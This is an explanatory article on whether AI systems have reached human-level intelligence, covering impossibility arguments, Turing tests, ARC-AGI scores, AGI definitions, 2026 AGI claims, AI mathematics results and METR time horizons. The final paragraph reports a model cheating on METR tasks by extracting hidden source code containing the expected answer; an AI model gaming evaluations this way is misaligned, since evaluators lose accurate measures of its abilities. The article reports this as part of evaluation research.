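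Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow grammar. A learner can exploit such regularities if it has a suitable **inductive bias**, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. The networks that learned ImageNet, for example, test every part of a picture for the same small features, such as edges. No bias is better than any other when averaged over all conceivable problems, but one bias can be much better than another on the problems that actually arise. Nobody has proved whether a good enough bias exists for human behaviour as a whole.

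A defender of the theorem could point out that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, including a hash. Some human behaviour would then be as unlearnable as the labels made with a secret key. Guerzhoy replied that learning becomes much easier if the data include the intermediate steps, or a computer program for the same algorithm. If the data leave out the key, neither a machine nor another person can predict the result, but a machine with the key could do the calculation as well as anyone. So this kind of unlearnable behaviour doesn't rule out performance equivalence.

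*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists the rebuttal as published that year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the original paper. Van Rooij and Guest maintain their conclusion, repeating in a Radboud University news item about a later paper on psychology that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

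### What a sound proof would need

Repairing the argument must start with a definition of human-level performance precise enough to use in a theorem. Panigrahy and Sharan gave one for their result about systems that people trust never to be wrong, and their result was correspondingly narrow. Van Rooij and colleagues define success precisely but say almost nothing mathematical about the human data, so their proof applies equally to photographs.

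The next step would be to describe those data and show that they contain something as hard to learn as the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. The hard part must also matter, since a proof about people who encrypt messages with hidden keys would not show that a machine can't do an engineer's job. The proof would also have to cover ordinary cases as well as the worst ones, hold for every inductive bias a learner might have, and give some idea of how much computation learning would take at the lengths people deal with. Guerzhoy doubts that cognitive science is advanced enough to do this.

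Such a proof would still apply only to machines that learn from examples of human behaviour. Engineers might also copy a brain's structure, or let a system learn by trial and error, as programs have done in chess. To exclude every method, a proof would have to account for how human intelligence arose. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes produced people, and producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Nobody can entirely exclude such luck, because of the observation selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described. But a sceptic who relies on such luck needs evidence from biology as well as a theorem about computation.

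## Tests for human-level intelligence and their results

Showing whether a machine equals human intelligence requires first deciding what would count as equal. Researchers have proposed tests since 1950. Some require the machine to pass for a person, while others measure how well it learns something new or how broad its abilities are. Machines have now passed several of the best-known tests, usually without persuading the sceptics.

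### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing began his paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) with a party game. A man and a woman sit in one room and exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another, who has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Most researchers now use a simpler version, the **Turing test**, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and has to pick the person.

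Turing set no time limit or pass mark for his test. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a separate forecast for around the year 2000, not the test's criterion. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing guessed that it would be at least 100 years before a machine did well with no questions barred.

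People have often used Turing's forecast as a pass mark anyway. In 2014 the organizers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, because it had convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats. The program pretended to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges excused its ignorance and its odd English.

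### The Loebner Prize

The American businessman Hugh Loebner began paying for a yearly Turing test in 1991. Judges typed messages to programs and to people, and ranked them by how human they seemed. The best program won a bronze medal and a small cash prize. Loebner also offered larger prizes for a program that judges could not tell from a person, but nobody had won them when the contest stopped after 2019.

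In the first contest, half of the ten judges took the winning program, PC Therapist, for a person. Its chosen topic was "whimsical conversation", which made nonsense look like wit. Three judges also mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer, because they thought no human could know so much.

The winning programs mostly matched phrases in the judge's message to stored replies and changed the subject when they found no match. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, complained in 1994 that the contest rewarded such tricks and did nothing for research. Marvin Minsky offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to stop. They had a good case, because the winning programs could do nothing else that needs intelligence.

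### Language models and the five-minute chat

Large language models do much better. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026; preprint 2025) recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online survey platform. Each judge had a split screen, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and decided after five minutes which was the person. A typical game contained only about eight messages.

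The models' scores depended heavily on their instructions. With a "persona" prompt telling it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 56 percent with the same prompt. When Jones and Bergen told the two models only that they were taking part in a Turing test, the scores fell to 36 and 38 percent respectively. GPT-4o, which also lacked the persona, scored 21 percent, slightly less than the 23 percent of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, so a low score on this test is poor evidence of low ability.

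A high score can also mislead, because judges who could not tell a machine from a person would choose the machine half the time. Judges who chose it 73 percent of the time were detecting a real difference but misinterpreting it, so reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer in 73 percent of games. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges tended to trust a partner who made typing errors, didn't know something or avoided formal language. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Turing expected some of this, writing that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic or its accuracy would give it away.

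Pass marks also differ between versions of the test. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single partner and says whether it is human. *Who are you?* reports that in one such study real people convinced the judge only 66 percent of the time, and the best GPT-4 prompt did so 49.7 percent of the time, well below the human rate. In a much larger online game, 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot and guessed which it was. They were right in 68 percent of all games and in 60 percent of games against a bot.

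### Longer conversations

Readers of the forum post *Large language models pass the Turing test* disputed whether a result from chats as short as five minutes should count. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats. GPT-5 passed for the human 59 percent of the time, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, went further and set no time limit at all. In May 2026, 36 people played in Finnish for between 30 and 100 minutes against ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers expected the model to fail, because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They also left the model to write its own role instructions from the description that the human players received. They scored the judges by

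(correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided),

which is 1 if every judge is right and about 0 if they are guessing. In the final verdicts 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, for a score of 0.03.

With only 36 judges, the experiment leaves the true score uncertain. By a standard calculation from the published figures, it could be from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at 0.36 judges would be right about 68 percent of the time. The model passed because the experiment did not detect a difference, but this does not show that there is none. The result still counts against Bergen's suggestion that models need people to tell them how to seem human.

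Better judges would probably identify more machines. The Finnish players scored worst (−0.35) when they relied on colloquial language and best (0.29) when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen also mention a test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. When other researchers followed Turing's instructions closely and removed the time limit, almost every participant identified GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, as the machine.

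### The bet for 2029

The best-known wager on the Turing test has much stricter terms. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass by 2029. The loser's $10,000 goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer has to do two things:

1. convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
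2. get a median ranking for humanness at least as high as those of two of the three people.

A perfect imitator could still lose. Suppose the judges cannot tell the candidates apart, and each picks one of the four at random as the machine. The computer then fools any one judge with probability 3/4, and at least two of the three with probability

3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ ≈ 0.84.

A machine as convincing as the three people it competes against would meet the ranking condition only somewhat more than half the time, since it has to tie with or outrank two of them. The bet is still open, and the published tests involve far less interviewing than the 24 hours it requires.

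### Learning something new

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thought tests of skill were poor measures of intelligence because a program can become good at almost anything with enough practice or data. With the paper, he published a set of puzzles now called **ARC-AGI-1**.

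Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, for example by filling each closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with every square correct. The puzzles require no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and what an object is.

The best program in the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles. Progress was slow until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with far more computing. Chollet's team released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top contest entry that year scored 24 percent. A year later the winner scored 91.25 percent and three other teams passed 85 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Contest entries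 must run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard using an open Chinese model on four small processors. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another process revised their answers.

A method can score well on puzzles of a fixed type even if it works only on that type. A network with 76 million adjustable parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. It beat the previous year's best contest entry, though few people would call such a small network generally intelligent.

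**ARC-AGI-3**, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, discover what the controls do, guess the goal and then reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play first. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. Under the scoring rule published at the launch, a system that needs more actions than the baseline gets

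(human actions ÷ system's actions)²

for the level. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it earns 25 percent, and if it needs 100 it earns 1 percent. A score near zero can therefore hide some clumsy successes.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported early scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Four months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent on the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapter made for OpenAI's models. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with the scores Faisal gave for later models.

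| Model, with month of 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3 evidently measures something that the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 did not. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the start-up Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

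### Why Astra has two scores

In the standard set-up, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays, but loses the hidden reasoning behind them. The adapter keeps that reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the adapter made more difference than the model's reasoning setting. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, 34 points more than at the maximum setting without it.

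OpenAI had argued in July that the standard set-up held its models back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same two features turned on, finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the later results for Google's and Anthropic's models show the same pattern.

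Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had played without the adapter. A fair comparison uses the standard set-up, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent, about eight times Sol's score two months earlier.

The standard set-up is better for comparing companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after machines could finish the games.

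ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is an AGI. It had said at the launch that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this in September. The games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal, whereas much of ordinary life is open-ended. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but also said it was not proof, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

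### Measuring breadth

A test with only one kind of task cannot show breadth, however hard the task is. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus, published "A Definition of AGI". The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It sets tasks for ten broad abilities, taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, and scores each ability out of 10.

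| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profile is more informative than the total. Adding the scores, as Hendrycks and his co-authors did, implies that strength in mathematics can make up for a lack of memory, and in many jobs it can't. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero for long-term memory would score 90 percent, yet it would start every working day with no memory of the previous ones. Multiplying the ten scores would give it zero. Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that companies disguise such gaps, for instance by letting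 a model take in an enormous amount of text at once instead of giving it a memory. The condensed record in the ARC-AGI-3 adapter may be such a disguise. It works well for a short game, but it doesn't show that the model could remember a colleague from last year.

The definition also leaves out physical skill, and it weights the ten abilities equally for convenience. GPT-5 is several versions old, so its score of 57 percent does not describe the systems of late 2026.

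"Levels of AGI" (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates AI systems separately on breadth and performance. A system is "competent" if it matches at least half of skilled adults, "expert" if it reaches the top tenth, "virtuoso" if it reaches the top hundredth, and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. A chess program can therefore be superhuman but narrow. The paper rated ChatGPT and similar systems of the time as "emerging" AGI, the lowest general level, about equal to an unskilled person or slightly better. The scheme provides a useful vocabulary, but it did not come with a set of tasks for testing systems, so two people can put the same system at different levels and neither can prove the other wrong.

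In March 2026, DeepMind published a cognitive framework intended to fill that gap. It lists ten abilities, including attention, learning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults. Each system would then have a profile showing where it falls within the human range.

### Ten tasks for 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose concrete achievements instead. In December 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

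1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarize it accurately;
2. answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
3. write engaging short biographies without inventing facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
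7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help;
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition;
10. turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it doesn't. Brundage breaks even on average only if the chance of success is 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent.

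A panel of judges is to decide the result, so any earlier count is unofficial. Translating proofs looks closest to done, since OpenAI has used Astra to formalize and check a long mathematical proof. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence about learning video games, although its games are much simpler than commercial ones. Reliability is the difficulty with biographies and legal briefs, because one invented court case spoils a brief. Seven of the ten tasks don't require work at the level of a major prize, but seven successes are too few for Brundage to win, so AI must also succeed at a book, a screenplay or a discovery. The mathematical results of 2026 make a discovery the most likely of the three.

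The tasks are an odd standard for human equivalence because hardly anyone could do eight of them. The bet also allows a different AI system to do each task.

### One system on many tests

In September 2026, after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI said that AGI had arrived, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It found no generally accepted test and a very uneven record for Astra. By OpenAI's figures, Astra solved 97.6 percent of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer through its screen, 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests working by typed commands, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests automating work. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how people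 would do on the same tasks.

Nobody had tried Astra on some of the other tests. The AGI Society could cite imitation game results only for earlier GPT models. Its list of proposed tests also includes the coffee test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, and AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines must do the jobs people are paid for. A language model would need to be connected to a robot to make coffee. The Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's most striking mathematical proof that month came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to check it.

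### When changing the test is justified

Critics of AI have a reputation for changing their standard for intelligence once a machine meets it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed this up around 1970 by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with the game. But Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, could only play chess.

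Hofstadter was right to change his mind about chess. Passing a test is evidence of general intelligence only if systems without it would usually fail. Suppose people believe a narrow program has a 1 percent chance of passing and a generally intelligent one is certain to pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is generally intelligent by 1/0.01, or 100. If they learn that half of all well-designed narrow programs can pass, the factor drops to 1/0.5, or 2. People learned something like this about chess from Deep Blue, and about brief, forgiving conversations from the Loebner winners. Look-up tables raise a similar worry only in principle, whereas engineers have built the chess programs and the chatbots.

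Changing the standard is justified if critics can name an ability that the test was supposed to indicate and show that the successful machine lacks it, but not merely because a machine passed. It also helps to state a test's limits in advance, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-3. People who called the Turing test decisive until 2025 and then dismissed it have more to explain. They can fairly point to the persona prompts and the role of typing errors in five-minute chats, but they would need a better answer if a machine met Kapor and Kurzweil's terms.

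Replacing each test with a harder one creates another problem, because a new test built from tasks that current machines fail will always make them look far behind, whatever else they can do. ARC Prize looks for such tasks because its series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That criterion works only as long as the tasks really are easy for ordinary people. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. Many people would fail such a test too, so a machine that failed it might still be their equal.

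## Whether the systems of 2026 have reached human level

By early 2026, language models had passed enough tests for some researchers to call the question settled. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* that February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes and wrote that "the evidence is clear". All four work at UC San Diego, in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. One of them, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.

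### The case for yes

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. People are the standard example of having enough, and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.
2. No individual person has mastered every field or avoids all mistakes, so a machine doesn't have to either.
3. People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head. The same kind of evidence should count for a machine.
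4. Current LLMs supply more of this evidence than people ask of one another.
5. So current LLMs have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson described for the university. The Turing-test level consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level consists of gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level consists of revolutionary discoveries and consistently outperforming leading experts. Chen and colleagues held that LLMs had reached the first two levels. They considered superhuman evidence sufficient but not required to show human-level intelligence, since hardly any person could supply it.

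This claim is about performance. In *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Tech Policy Press), the critic Eryk Salvaggio understood that it attributes no self-knowledge to a machine, and for that reason he did not find it useful.

Nobody masters everything, and a lawyer who knows no chemistry is not less intelligent for it. But nearly every adult remembers what happened at work yesterday and gets better at a job by doing it, so a machine that can't do this lacks an ordinary human ability. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) also thought it too generous to excuse the machine for not matching specialists, since it has far more data, memory and energy than any person.

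Another philosophy blog, *Turing cycles* (2026), objected to the question, arguing that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

### Statistics and pigeons

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* under the title *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. In a longer version posted by Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accused Chen and colleagues of weakening the meaning of AGI. For the original standard they pointed to a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measured the intelligence of an agent π as

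Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. The formula captures flexibility well, but it sets no passing score, and nobody can calculate *K* in general. It therefore can't show by itself that LLMs fall short of people. That would require testing both in the same environments, as ARC Prize later did with its small games.

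Marcus and his co-authors also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, which seems little for a general intelligence. But this was a forecast, and firms' gains from a technology also depend on its price, regulation and how quickly managers change their habits.

Critics of the claim that these systems had reached human level argued mainly that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more recent experiment, people and LLMs rated how reliable news sources were, and their verdicts often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to lower their confidence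 or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

That experiment shows why easy tests deserve distrust. It gives little reason to distrust behaviour as evidence, because the researchers found the difference by looking at what the models did in uncertain cases. Giving pigeons a different task likewise reveals their limits.

### If the mechanism is known

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* that April, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argued that it is unfair to compare LLMs with people. People have to explain one another's behaviour by intelligence because nobody fully understands how the mind works, whereas engineers know how an LLM works because they built it to predict text. On this view, that mechanism is enough to explain what an LLM does without appealing to intelligence. Establishing AGI would require showing that a system does something its known mechanism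 cannot explain.

No machine could meet this condition, because everything a working computer does follows from its mechanism. People would fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, and it would be odd if that explanation proved that nobody had ever been intelligent. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, wrote that such a proof is not impossible in principle, but it is hard to see what it would look like.

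"It predicts text" is also a very incomplete explanation, because it describes what engineers trained the network to do but not how the network does it. A chess program's moves all follow from its electronics, but it is still true and informative to say that the program looks ahead. Bergen told Johnson that people had built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci's asymmetry may matter for mental equivalence, where behaviour is only indirect evidence, but performance equivalence doesn't depend on how much anyone knows about the mechanism.

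### Initiative and bodies

Philosophers who discussed the commentary on Daily Nous found its treatment of agency too quick. Chen and colleagues admitted that LLMs form no independent goals and usually act only when a user starts them, but replied that the Oracle of Delphi, if it always answered correctly, would count as intelligent even though it waited for questions. Will Conner objected that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively, which would mean that LLMs could never have it.

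The oracle shows that something can be intelligent without initiative. But the commentary uses a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, and deciding what needs doing is one of those tasks. A good office manager, for example, notices that a supplier has stopped replying before anyone asks. Evidence now counts against Conner's stronger claim that LLMs are incapable of this in principle. ARC-AGI-3 requires models to work out the goal for themselves, and models were able to do this by September.

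Chen and colleagues called the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias" and cited Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Daniel Story pointed out that their starting definition refers to what humans can do, and people use some cognitive abilities to control their movements. Conner added that Hawking was not a brain in a vat. Both were right, but Chen and colleagues could answer them by limiting the claim to intellectual tasks, as performance equivalence does. A machine would then not need to control a body to meet the standard.

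### "AGI has arrived"

In September executives took up the claim, which professors had made earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The article concludes that AGI had become a marketing term. The AGI Society quoted another interview, in which Brockman said he personally thought "we're there".

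A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Huang had a stake in the matter, because OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and had another 400,000 coming (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

Neither of them said what they meant by AGI, though OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a declaration of AGI would once have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology. The companies replaced this clause with fixed dates in April 2026, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 an AGI. The essay also records that OpenAI's leaders disagreed. About a week before Brockman's briefing, the chief executive,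 Sam Altman, said that the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system that deserved the name by the end of the year. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the company 80 percent of the way there.

Academics were mostly unconvinced. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to OpenAI's definitions because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, and "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, or at what. Marcus was pleased that Astra built explicit symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he had long recommended, but said the key question was how robust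 this ability was. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

According to the essay in Huxiu, so much disagreement proves that AGI has not arrived, because a machine that had achieved it would end the debate. That doesn't follow, because people who mean different things by AGI would go on disagreeing whatever the machine could do, and anyone who agrees with Searle would deny that even a machine that performed perfectly understood anything.

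### Mathematics between February and November

Marcus and his co-authors had dismissed AI's mathematical results as fast searching and recombining of known techniques, a fair description when they wrote. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, then deleted the post after a mathematician explained that the model had only found solutions in existing papers. Early in 2026, researchers who had used AI on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős warned, in a passage quoted on Leiter Reports, that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. Another contributor there argued that LLMs can only interpolate between things they have seen, and saw no reason to expect original proofs from them.

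The description was out of date within months. Huxiu reports that on August 1 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, one of them open since 1999, with proofs that a computer could check. In September, according to the AGI Society, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalize and verify it.

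On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (Retraction Watch, October 2026), which also gives the count of problems. "New Math from OpenAI" (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

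A release the same day included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, finding solutions even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard. The proof is hard to describe as recombination. Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

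In November OpenAI settled how fast anyone can multiply large matrices (tables of numbers). The school method takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* matrices, so doubling *n* means eight times the work. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Doubling *n* then means about 4.8 times the work, and no method can have a lower exponent. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis also dates from November.

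These results are revolutionary discoveries by any reasonable measure, so they meet half of the superhuman standard that Chen and colleagues had called sufficient but not required. The 9 percent success rate doesn't count against them, since no mathematician could make progress on 372 open problems either. The results don't meet the other half, which is steady superiority over leading experts across a range of fields. Most of the striking results are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a computer can check each answer, so engineers can train a model by trial and error on a huge number of problems. Mathematics is far broader than chess, but Deep Blue is still a reason for caution about inferring general ability from one subject. Much of the work also came from models that OpenAI has not released, so outsiders can't find out what else those models do well or badly.

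### Longer tasks and higher reliability

Software is the best-measured kind of professional work. The evaluation group METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and records how long the people took. It uses the results to estimate a model's **time horizon**, which is how long a task can take a person before the model's chance of completing it falls below a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the estimates. At a 50% probability, a horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person ten hours. Many reports wrongly describe the horizon as the time a model can work alone.

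In February 2026 the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes, nearly two working days. When METR required success 80 percent of the time, the horizon fell to 1 hour 3 minutes. Huxiu reports a similar drop for GPT-6, from 12 hours to 70 minutes, but these figures are so close to those for Opus 4.6 that they may describe the older model.

METR's statistical method makes it possible to estimate what happens at higher standards. It assumes that the chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t* is

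*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off with length. The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply that *b* is about 0.53. The 90 percent horizon would then be about 14 minutes and the 95 percent horizon about 3. These last two numbers stretch the curve beyond the levels that METR reports, so they are only rough. But many jobs require that sort of reliability. An accountant who got one tax return in five wrong would not keep many clients.

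People fail at long tasks too, so models should be compared with a human success rate below 100 percent. Models have also improved since February. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the 80 percent horizon kept doubling at that rate, it would have reached about five hours by November.

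Measuring whether AI systems have reached human level has become harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, which they detected more often than in any other public model they had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November and included much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

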